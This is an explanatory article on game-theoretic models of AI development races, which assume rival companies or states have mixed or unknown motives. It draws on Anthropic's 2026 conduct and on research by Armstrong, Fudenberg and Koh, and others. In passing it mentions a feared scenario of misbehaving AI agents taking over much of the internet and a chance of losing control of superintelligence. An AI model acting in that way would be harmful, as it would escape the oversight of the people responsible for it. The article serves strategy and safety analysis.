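# How to model rivals with mixed or unclear motives in AI strategy

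## What does an analyst assume when modelling a rival?

The right AI strategy for a government or company depends on what other organisations building the same technology do, so analysts who advise on strategy have to model these rivals. A rival here means any company, government or other actor whose choices about AI affect the outcome for the client. Most rivals in AI have mixed motives. They want profit, power or national security, and many of them also want to avoid a disaster that would hit everyone. Outsiders cannot observe how much weight a rival gives each motive, so the analyst has to assume either that the rival is hostile, out for itself at others' expense and ready to break any agreement, or that its aims are mixed. The choice changes the advice, since there is little point in offering restraint to a rival that will only exploit it.

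Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, shows how hard the choice can be. In September its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI firms should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. Anthropic released a new model ten days later and a stronger pair on 9 November, for which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists gains in coding, reasoning and vision. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest public offering on record. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares closed 15.9% up, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

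On a charitable reading, Anthropic fears a disaster and stays in front because a careful leader can get its competitors to be careful too. Amodei (2026) says this himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that competitors copy responsible practices that win recruits and customers, and that they copy the leading company most, but he concedes a "real tension" because being ahead speeds up the whole field. Consistent with this reading, Anthropic deliberately held back some of its November models' ability to do AI research when it trained them, leaving it at the level of the September model, as Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026) reported.

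The sceptical reading is that Anthropic wants revenue and position, and that talk of slowing down commits it to little and helps it sell. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal newsletter, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, while the products that bring in money this quarter arrived on time. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a third reading from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. All three readings fit every event in the previous paragraphs. The cap on research ability fits the charitable one slightly better, though a sceptic would answer that the public has only the company's word for it.

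### Capability, belief, motive and intention

Arguments about a company like this often go wrong because they run four different things together.

Capability is what an actor can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate is about capability, and it would be the same whatever the company's motives were.

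An actor's beliefs are what it takes to be true about the technology and other actors. Amodei believes a badly behaved swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He also believes that a general halt is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone who shared all his values but thought the danger was thirty years away would run the company differently.

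Motive is what an actor wants, meaning which outcomes it prefers to others and how strongly. Intention is what it plans to do, such as starting the delayed training run in January if the safety work is far enough along. An actor forms its intentions by choosing among the things it can do, based on what it believes and what it wants.

A rival's capability or conduct alone is not enough to establish its motive. Military planners tend to infer motive from capability, assuming that a rival that could attack means to. Commentators on AI more often infer it from conduct, assuming that a company that races must want to win at any cost. But a company that hates the race may also join it if it believes a competitor is a month from finishing. To infer motive from conduct, the analyst needs to know what the rival believes, and those beliefs are usually as hidden as the motive.

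### Three sources of ambiguity

Calling a rival's motives "mixed or unclear" can mean three things, and they call for different treatment in a model.

A rival may hold several aims at once. Amodei's two essays include the aims of curing disease, succeeding commercially, keeping authoritarian states from developing powerful AI first and avoiding catastrophe, and none of these seems insincere on its face. Even a perfectly informed observer would find mixed motives here. The analyst represents them by giving each aim a weight and working out how the rival would rank the possible outcomes with all its aims combined.

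Or the rival may have a settled ranking that outsiders do not know. Tech Trenches identifies this problem, noting that both the training calendar and the reason for changing it are private. In this case the analyst needs several possible models of the rival and a probability for each.

Third, the rival may have no single ranking to find, because it consists of groups that disagree. In the week of the September essay, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) compares his warning with Amodei's and finds that the two men agree point for point on the diagnosis but differ on what to do. Investors who have just bought shares presumably want something different from either. When a company appears from outside to change its mind, one faction may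 have won an argument. To capture this, an analyst has to include the factions in the model, or at least some rule for how they settle their disputes, because adding weights or probabilities is not enough.

The three can occur together, and in Anthropic's case they probably do. The commentator thezvi writes in the newsletter post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and at other times is forced to act by pressures that are hard to see. Any of the three could explain that record.

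### Race or hold: two games

Game theory can state such assumptions compactly. A game has players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. Payoffs bring motives into the model because they reflect everything a player cares about, which can include safety or spite as well as money. In the simplest examples, only the order of the payoffs matters, so 4 is better than 3 but it makes no difference by how much.

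An analyst's choice of players is itself an assumption. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) treat two countries as the players and assume that governments steer their companies. Other analysts treat companies as the players and leave governments out.

Suppose two players can each either race (develop at full speed) or hold (slow down for the sake of safety), and each chooses without seeing the other's choice. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Two self-interested players could get stuck there even if the outcome is good for neither.

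The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game of this kind. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Race | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives a player 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races, so racing is better whatever the rival does. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding. Both racing is the only equilibrium. A promise to hold does not help unless something enforces it, because each player would gain by breaking the promise and knows the other would too.

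Suppose the payoff for racing while the rival holds is 3 instead of 5, and the other payoffs stay the same. The lone racer might, for example, fear an accident that would hurt it too.

| Stag hunt | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is the stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The best reply to a rival that holds is now to hold, and the best reply to one that races is still to race. There are two equilibria, one where both hold and one where both race, and each player prefers the first. Doubt about whether the other will hold keeps them from it. A player that holds while the other races gets 0, the worst result in the table, so with these numbers holding is the better choice only if the rival is more than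 two-thirds likely to hold too.

An adviser's task depends on which table applies. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs through penalties or rewards, while reassurance may be enough in the stag hunt.

Which table fits the AI race? Abraham and colleagues show that the same two countries can face either. In their model the country that first builds artificial general intelligence, a system able to stand in for human thought on most important tasks, receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both go at the normal pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. But as soon as either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for the risk of a catastrophe from rushed development. Accelerating against a country that does not is therefore worth it when

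(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the improvement in a country's chance of winning times the size of the prize. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2, and mutual restraint gives each country 6. With c = 1, a lone racer gets 7, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 3, a lone racer gets only 5, and the game has the same payoff ordering as the stag hunt above (the RAND study uses the broader name "coordination game").

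Both countries want to be first exactly as much in one case as in the other, and only their estimate of the danger differs. A government that accelerates may therefore be greedy, or it may think the risk is low, and an analyst using the model can't tell which from the choice alone. The paper describes its model as simple. Both countries have the same payoffs and the same information, so neither has to guess at the other's aims. If anything, this makes the result more telling, because even two identical, fully informed players can end up in either game.

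### Hostility and conflict of interests

In both tables, each player cares only about its own payoff. To see what hostility would add, suppose that both players in the stag hunt care only about how far ahead they are. Each then values an outcome at its own original payoff minus the rival's.

| Zero-sum game | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0, 0 | −3, 3 |
| Race | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

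The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Racing is best whatever the rival does. The two sides have nothing to negotiate about, because no outcome is better than another for both. In the stag hunt, both sides could gain by holding together, and that gain has disappeared here only because the players' preferences have changed.

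Most real rivalries lie between pure conflict and perfect harmony. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling called them mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are examples. "Mixed" describes each player's relation to the other, who is both partner and opponent, and not whether a player is torn between its own aims. A company that wants only profit can be in a mixed-motive game, and so can a fanatic, provided there is some outcome that he and his enemy both want to avoid.

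Evidence that a rival's interests conflict with ours is therefore not evidence that the rival is hostile. For example, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that maximise profit and care about a disaster only because it would end that profit. Each firm's progress reduces the other's earnings, so their interests conflict. Yet when the danger is high enough, both firms racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and an equilibrium in which they restrain themselves remains.

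The adversarial assumption is the modelling choice to treat a rival as seeking its own advantage at others' expense and as breaking any agreement when that benefits it. A rival can break agreements without malice, as every player in the prisoner's dilemma does when an agreement is unenforced and breaking it is advantageous. In that game a hostile rival and a merely selfish one both race, so an analyst who confuses them will still predict the right move. The confusion matters when the client can change the game, for example through a treaty that fines a country for racing while the other holds. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the fine deters a selfish rival once it exceeds 1, the difference between the payoffs of 5 for cheating and 4 for holding. A rival that cares only about being ahead gains 5 by cheating, so the fine has to exceed 5. An adviser who presumes hostility may therefore reject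 a treaty that would have worked.

Analysts can usefully sort rivals by how they rank racing and holding. Game theorists call a player's private characteristics its type, and three types cover most of the positions analysts take about AI rivals. A dominance seeker prefers to race whatever the others do. A conditional cooperator prefers to hold if it expects others to hold, and otherwise races. A safety-first actor holds even when others race, for instance because it thinks a second racer would make disaster much more likely. The payoffs below illustrate each type.

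| Type | Both hold | Races, rival holds | Both race | Holds, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance seeker | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional cooperator | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Safety-first actor | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The top row is the prisoner's dilemma again. The label "dominance seeker" sometimes describes a rival's character, but it also covers a firm that wishes nobody harm if it rates the prize high and the danger low. Convincing that firm that the danger is greater may move it down a row, but the same evidence could leave a spiteful rival where it was.

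### What makes a scenario realistic

Tables like these leave out time, accidents and personalities, but a scenario includes them. It describes how events could unfold from a stated starting point, as named or invented actors make decisions and face the consequences. Authors write scenarios to explore what might happen and to find weak points in a plan, so a scenario can be worth reading even if its author thinks it unlikely.

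Here, a story is "realistic" if each decision is one that an actor with those aims and beliefs would plausibly make. How grim the ending is and whether the technology arrives on the right date don't matter. A story in which a government seizes its competitor's data centres can be realistic if the government has reasons that would persuade a real one to do so, while a story of patient diplomacy is unrealistic if the diplomats hold back only to serve the plot.

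An author who puts a company like Anthropic into a scenario has to reconcile its actions with the motive they give it. If the company seeks dominance, the author must explain why it weakened its own models at AI research, and "it was good publicity before the share offering" might do. If it puts safety first, the author must explain why it released stronger models in November while others raced. The September essay is easiest to explain if the company is a conditional cooperator because, as Infobae observed, the company promised to let outsiders watch whatever others did, but made every real slowdown depend on someone else. The six-week delay in November fits less neatly, because Anthropic did not make it depend on its rivals. An author could still write the delay as a first move that gave up little, by a company that hopes others will follow. Readers could then ask whether the company would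 do the same again if nobody followed.

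## How do models of an AI race turn a rival's motives into numbers?

The payoffs in the tables above were assumed. To model an actual race, an analyst has to derive them from how much each player cares about winning, about avoiding a disaster, and about who wins if it loses. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reduces all differences in motive to a single number, called enmity. Several later models extend the one in that paper.

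### Enmity and the risk of disaster

In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everybody.

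A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team does not mind who wins safely if e = 0, but finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and each knows the other's capability. The stronger team sets its safety at 0.35, which gives it a score of 0.45. To win, the weaker team would have to cut its safety below 0.15, so winning would be worth less than 0.15 to it. If enmity is 0.5, losing is worth half of 0.35, or 0.175, so the weaker team lets its rival win. If enmity is 1, losing is worth nothing, so the weaker team cuts its safety to just under 0.15 for a small chance of a safe win.

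The stronger team can anticipate this, so it chooses the highest safety at which the weaker team would still rather lose. That level is Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is the gap between the teams' capabilities. In the example the gap is 0.2, so the winner's safety is 0.4 at enmity 0.5 and 0.2 at enmity 1. Averaged over all the capabilities two teams might have when μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 0.42 at enmity 0.5 and 0.67 at enmity 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this case public information.

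With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team then has the most reason to gamble, because it would rarely win by being careful. In equilibrium, a team's safety is its capability divided by en − e + 1, where n is the number of teams, so with two teams the divisor is 1 + e. The more capable team still wins, and with two teams and μ = 1 its capability averages 2/3. Its safety therefore averages 0.33 at enmity 1 and 0.44 at enmity 0.5. For any number of teams the risk of disaster is

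1 − nμ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)),

as long as μ is no larger than en − e + 1.

In the remaining case, no team knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this resembled the situation of AI researchers at the time, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If every team has the same safety s and one team cuts its own by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, so it gains εes/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, every team chooses full safety.

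The table gives the risk of disaster in all three cases.

| Two teams, μ = 1 | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

How much a rival's motives matter depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes all the risk if they know no team's capability, more than a third of it if they know every team's, and only a sixth if each knows just its own. The zero in the table is less reassuring than it looks, because 0.5 is the highest enmity at which the risk is zero, and at 0.6 it is already 0.17.

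Under private information, risk remains even when enmity is almost zero. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk given by the formula above approaches 1/3 as e approaches 0. The teams' scores are then so close that a team taking slightly more care could lose to a much more careless rival. It cuts corners to prevent that, although it has almost no other reason to care who wins.

Enmity is the only motive that varies in this model. All teams have the same enmity towards one another and rate a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could be above 1 but leave those values out of the paper. A team with enmity above 1 would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory, so the model excludes the most hostile rival an analyst might worry about.

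### What enmity measures

A team can have high enmity without any ill will, although the word suggests hatred. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) extend the model to states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and give two reasons why enmity might be high. First, the states may already be rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose, for example, that the United States would have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Second, the technology may be so powerful that losing is dangerous whoever wins. By contrast, even bitter rivals are unlikely to take many risks to be first with a new fighter jet, because coming second does them little harm.

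A company that would go bankrupt if it lost could therefore have an enmity close to 1 while wishing its competitors well. An analyst who treated enmity as a measure of hostility would make the mistake, described earlier, of inferring hostility from a conflict of interests.

The rules of the race can also change the number. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to the model: firms promise in advance to give a share τ of any enormous AI profits to good causes, provided all their competitors promise the same. Losing then hurts less, since part of the winner's prize goes to something the loser values too. The firms behave as if their enmity were

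e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd),

where d is how bad a firm finds it that the money goes to those causes, on the same scale as e. Suppose enmity is 0.8, firms pledge half their profits, and d is 0.4. Effective enmity falls to 0.5, and with two teams, μ = 1 and public information the risk of disaster falls from 0.59 to 0.42. No firm has come to like its competitors any better. The calculation does assume that the winner keeps its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with so much money might be able to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

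### Weights on a rival's success

Enmity measures how bad an actor considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A rivalry coefficient, usually written as a Greek letter such as ψ, describes only the actor's feelings about the rival. The actor values its own capability minus ψ times the rival's. At ψ = 0 it ignores the rival, and at ψ = 1 it cares only about its lead. At ψ = 0.5 it would give up one unit of its own progress to set the rival back by more than two. The formula leaves out disaster, so the modeller has to add that danger separately.

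The coefficient can be applied to payoffs as well as to capability. In the stag hunt above, each player gets 4 if both hold, while a player that races alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player that subtracts ψ times the other's payoff therefore values mutual holding at 4 − 4ψ and racing alone at 3. Once ψ exceeds 1/4, it races whatever the other does, so a fairly mild wish to see the other do badly is enough to turn a conditional cooperator into a dominance seeker.

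Psychologists use a similar number, called social value orientation, which can also represent goodwill. They ask people to choose between ways of dividing money between themselves and a stranger, and use the choices to estimate how much weight each person gives to the stranger's payoff. People who give it a positive weight are classed as prosocial, and those who give it no weight as individualists. Competitive people give it a negative weight and will accept less money for themselves if the stranger loses even more.

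In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a player whose weight on the other's payoff is below 1/4 races whatever the other does. Between 1/4 and 2/3 it is a conditional cooperator, and above 2/3 it holds even if the other races. Varying this one weight therefore produces all three types, but for different reasons than before. The earlier safety-first actor held because it feared that a second racer would make disaster more likely, whereas a player with a weight above 2/3 holds out of generosity. News that the technology is less dangerous than expected would change the fearful actor's behaviour but not the generous one's.

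Such a weight may not describe a company or a government well. The psychological tests involve individuals and usually small sums, whereas a company's board of directors is accountable to shareholders, who would soon demand an explanation if it gave money to a competitor out of generosity.

### When the motive is unknown

So far the analyst has known every number. In papers published in 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to model players who do not know one another's payoffs. The modeller lists the types each player might be, then gives each type payoffs and a probability. The game begins with a chance draw that assigns each player a type. Each player sees only its own type and picks the action that is best on average, given the types the others might have. An equilibrium specifies what every possible type would do, including types that no player turns out to have.

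Suppose the client has the stag-hunt payoffs and thinks its rival is a conditional cooperator with probability p and a dominance seeker otherwise. Suppose also, for now, that a conditional cooperator will hold. If the client holds, it gets 4 against a cooperator and 0 against a dominance seeker, an average of 4p. If it races, it gets 3 against a cooperator and 2 against a dominance seeker, an average of 2 + p. Holding is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least the two-thirds mentioned earlier.

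Now suppose that being overtaken costs the client −2 instead of 0, perhaps because the winner could dictate terms to it. Holding is worth 4p − 2(1 − p), and the threshold rises to 4/5. Both results follow from a rule about odds:

p / (1 − p) ≥ L / G.

If the rival races, L is what the client loses by holding instead of racing. If the rival holds, G is what the client gains by holding instead of racing. In the first calculation, L is 2 and G is 1, so the client needs odds of at least two to one that the rival will hold to justify holding itself. In the second, L is 4 and G is still 1, so it needs at least four to one.

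Two advisers can agree that a rival is 75% likely to be a conditional cooperator and still disagree about what to do, because only one of them thinks the client could tolerate being overtaken. Their disagreement may then be about the client's payoffs, even if it seems to be about the rival's character.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The calculation assumed that a conditional cooperator would hold, but it holds only if it expects the client to hold. So the client also has to estimate q, the probability that a cooperative rival would trust it to hold. The rival then holds with probability p × q, and this product must reach 2/3. If the client is 80% sure that its rival is a conditional cooperator, and 80% sure that such a rival would trust it, it should expect the rival to hold with a probability of only 64%. That is below 2/3, so with the stag-hunt payoffs the client should race.

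The rival must also decide whether to trust the client. That depends on what it thinks the client believes about it, which depends on what it thinks the client thinks it believes, and so on. A safety-first rival is easier to deal with because it holds regardless of what it believes about the client. Suppose the client thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival is a conditional cooperator, a 20% chance that it is a safety-first actor and a 30% chance that it is a dominance seeker. The chance that the rival holds is then 70% if conditional cooperators trust the client, which is high enough for the client to hold too, and 20% if they don't.

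*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts a public exchange from January 2026 that shows the difficulty. An interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said that he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Both men spoke like conditional cooperators. Even if both were sincere, each could safely pause only if the other believed him.

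Harsanyi's method usually stops the regress by assuming a common prior, which means that all players start from the same probabilities for every type and all know that they do. Suppose the prior makes each player a conditional cooperator with probability 0.7. Because 0.7 exceeds 2/3, the game has an equilibrium in which all conditional cooperators hold. It also has one in which they all race, and the prior does not determine which they will reach. If the probability is 0.6, only the racing equilibrium remains. Two conditional cooperators would then race each other, although each would have held if it could have seen the other's type.

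### Models in which capability is the unknown

Many AI-race models with incomplete information use Harsanyi's method to represent uncertainty about capability but assume that motives are known. In all three cases of the Armstrong model, for example, every team knows every other team's enmity, and the cases differ only in what teams know about capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues follow the same plan with a more realistic contest. In the original model the highest score always wins, whereas they allow for luck. If the two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

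exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m, called decisiveness, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance when m = 1 and a 99% chance when m = 10. States cut more corners as decisiveness rises, because each corner cut then improves their chances more.

Luck also changes how information affects safety. When capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart can take fewer risks, while states that find they are close together sacrifice safety to win. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information makes the race more dangerous than private information does when decisiveness is above about 6, and less dangerous when it is below.

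Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, apparently hoping that the Americans would give up. But he gave no proof, and American estimates already put the Soviet Union far ahead. The United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when it learned how wrong the estimates were, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. On this account, a mistake about capability drove the build-up. The case does not test the model, because they chose one historical example for each combination of gap size (small or large) and information (private or public). A historian could also explain the American programme by fear of Soviet intentions, but the model assumes that intentions are known.

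Motive and capability are hard to separate because either can produce the same conduct. In the private-information case of the Armstrong model, a team with safety of 0.4 may have a capability of 0.8 in a race where enmity is 1, or 0.6 where enmity is 0.5. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states deploy risky technologies, contains a similar ambiguity. A state that is behind refrains from using the technology until it catches up if the competitors are only moderately adversarial, but it also refrains if it is not very capable, so an observer cannot conclude from its restraint that it is friendly.

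In one extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how bad they find a disaster, and they expect democracies to mind it more than autocracies do. In the model, a democracy takes fewer safety precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to be less careful. As in the stag hunt, a careful state becomes less careful because of what it believes about its rival's motives. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point to tools for studying unknown motives outside the AI literature, in work on ordinary arms races by the political scientists Robert Jervis, Andrew Kydd and James Fearon, where states are unsure how much their opponents value the prize.

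### Rivals that never stop

*Racing to Ruin*, which appeared two months before *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, comes closer to making motive the unknown. Two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. Every further advance by the leading firm risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. In the part of the paper about trust, each firm is rational with probability p and otherwise "crazy", meaning that it never stops. The danger is high enough that a rational firm would like to stop at once if the other did too. Fudenberg and Koh do not say what a crazy firm wants, and the answer would make no difference to its competitor. In the terms used here, the crazy firm acts as a dominance seeker, while the rational firm acts as a conditional cooperator although it cares only about profit.

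News that one firm has stopped reaches the other after a random delay, so a rational firm can stop in two ways. It can stop first and hope that its rival is also rational and will follow when it hears. Or both firms can stop at a moment they both expect, but then each must resist the temptation to carry on while it waits for proof that the other has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the model with a discount rate of 0.1, a disaster rate of 1, and profits that grow at a rate of 0.5 with a firm's own progress and shrink at 0.25 with its rival's. Suppose the news takes two units of time to arrive on average. If both firms race forever, each can expect a total of 1.18 times its current rate of profit. A firm that stops while a crazy rival races on can expect 0.74, which is 0.44 less than if it had kept racing. A firm that stops first against a rational rival can expect 3.24, a gain of 2.07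 over racing. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.44 to 2.07, a probability of about 17%.

Stopping together requires less trust. If the rival is rational, each firm gets 10 if both stop at once, while a firm that waits for proof gets 5.45. If the rival is crazy, a firm that waits races forever but avoids the 0.44 it would lose by stopping. Stopping at the expected moment is therefore the better choice if the rival is at least 9% likely to be rational.

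These two thresholds divide trust into three ranges. Below 9%, the firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium, even if both are rational. Between 9% and 17%, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Above 17%, two rational firms may still race forever in some equilibria, but the probability that they do is limited and falls with the square of the odds that a firm is rational.

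The thresholds are far below the stag hunt's 2/3 because mutual racing is so much worse here. In the stag hunt, mutual racing still gives each player half of what mutual holding gives. With Fudenberg and Koh's numbers, it gives less than an eighth, so even a small chance that the rival is trustworthy justifies the risk of holding. This comparison doesn't show whether real companies are trustworthy, but it does imply that a government which considers a disaster nearly certain should offer restraint to some rivals that a government which considers it less likely would be right to distrust.

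Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make a firm less willing to stop. If a firm thinks its rival is about 8% likely to be rational, the two can stop together when news travels slowly, because waiting for proof would prolong the risk of disaster. Once the average delay falls below roughly 2.3 units of time, waiting is safe enough that each prefers to see the other stop first, so they no longer stop together. Stopping first becomes attractive only when the delay falls below about 0.6, because a rational rival would then follow almost immediately. In this model, a modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where a large one would help.

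### What the numbers leave out

All these models fix each player's type before the race begins. A crazy firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model stays crazy throughout, and enmity in the Armstrong model stays the same however close the race becomes. Real motives can change during a race, for example when a company takes on shareholders or a government loses an election. An actor may also want different things once it has more power, a possibility that a later section examines. A 70% probability that a rival is a conditional cooperator today is therefore little help in predicting its type in three years unless the modeller also specifies how types change.

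The common prior is even harder to defend when the players are governments. It requires two states with separate intelligence services and different political traditions to assign the same probabilities to each other's motives before seeing any private evidence. The reactions to Amodei's September essay suggest that they would not. Amodei presented his proposal as a safety measure, but the *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to hold back China. Without a common prior, a client that knows its own intentions are good can badly overestimate how much its rival trusts it. The value of q in the calculation above would then be wrong, and the client couldn't detect the error from what it knows about itself.

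Nobody has measured the parameters either. Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate enmity for any real laboratory or state, and the 9% and 17% above depend entirely on rates that Fudenberg and Koh picked for illustration. Uncertainty about technology can matter as much as uncertainty about motive. If μ rises from 1 to 2, capability counts for more and cutting corners for less. With two teams at enmity 1, the risk of disaster then falls to 0 under no information and to 0.42 under public information, the same values that halving enmity gave. In both cases the risk depends only on the ratio of μ to enmity, so an analyst who misjudges by a factor of two how much speed a team gains by dropping its precautions will get the risk as wrong as one who misjudges the rival's enmity by the same factor.

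## Do selfish rivals always race, and do well-meaning ones hold back?

In some models, selfish players restrain themselves without any treaty, and in others, players race because they fear a disaster. Yet people who argue about AI companies and governments often assume that an actor will race if it wants only money or power and hold back if it fears a disaster.

### Selfish firms that slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two profit-maximising firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. If that firm goes above this level, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the chance of disaster per unit of time (the hazard)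 grows with the gap.

A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The firms can race or "pace", which means advancing exactly as fast as safety research. If both pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) and escapes the hazard, so both are better off pacing when the hazard exceeds this loss. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow down too. It also escapes the hazard only if it is ahead, and only until the rival catches up.

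Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3 in one illustration, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The table shows one case below both boundaries, one between them and one above both. For simplicity, the hazard is the same at any distance above the safety level, and payoffs are multiples of a firm's current rate of profit.

| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | Which of the two is an equilibrium |
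|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

The firms have the same motive in every row. At a hazard of 0.3, they race because racing is more profitable for both, even allowing for the risk of disaster. At 0.7, their situation resembles a stag hunt. At 1.2, a firm with a small lead would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that never does. No row is a prisoner's dilemma. Whenever both firms would gain from pacing, pacing is an equilibrium, because each firm immediately sees if the other speeds up and can respond by doing the same.

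Racing at a hazard of 0.3 may still be bad for everyone else, since the firms count only their own lost profits from a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also cared about losses to society would find it easier to pace, and would both always race in fewer cases. Here the usual view that well-meaning rivals hold back more is right, but faster safety research would have the same effect. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and firms facing a hazard of 0.7 can no longer settle into permanent racing, even though they care no more about society than before.

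Firms show this kind of restraint only if they start close to the safety level. Even at a hazard of 1.2, two equally capable firms above that level would stop and wait for safety research only if it could catch up in less than about 0.19 units of time, where one unit is the time in which two racing firms' profits grow 2.7-fold. If the wait is any longer, they race permanently. An analyst who thinks that AI capabilities are already far ahead of safety research should therefore expect little voluntary restraint from these firms.

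The firms must also be able to see each other's progress. In an extension of the model, each firm's newest work stays hidden for a fixed time, until the firm deploys it. A firm can then build up a lead before its rival notices. At a hazard of 0.7, pacing remains an equilibrium only if the delay is at most 0.20 units of time, and at 0.9 the limit is 0.61. With a longer delay, both firms would still prefer pacing to racing, but neither can count on the other to pace. At a hazard of 1 or more, they can pace however long the delay, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even in secret.

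### Selfish states and a moratorium

Governments might behave the same way. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two self-interested states would each prefer a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost all economically relevant work. Each state either pauses, which makes its AI safe, or races, which speeds it up but creates a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. The researchers base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers.

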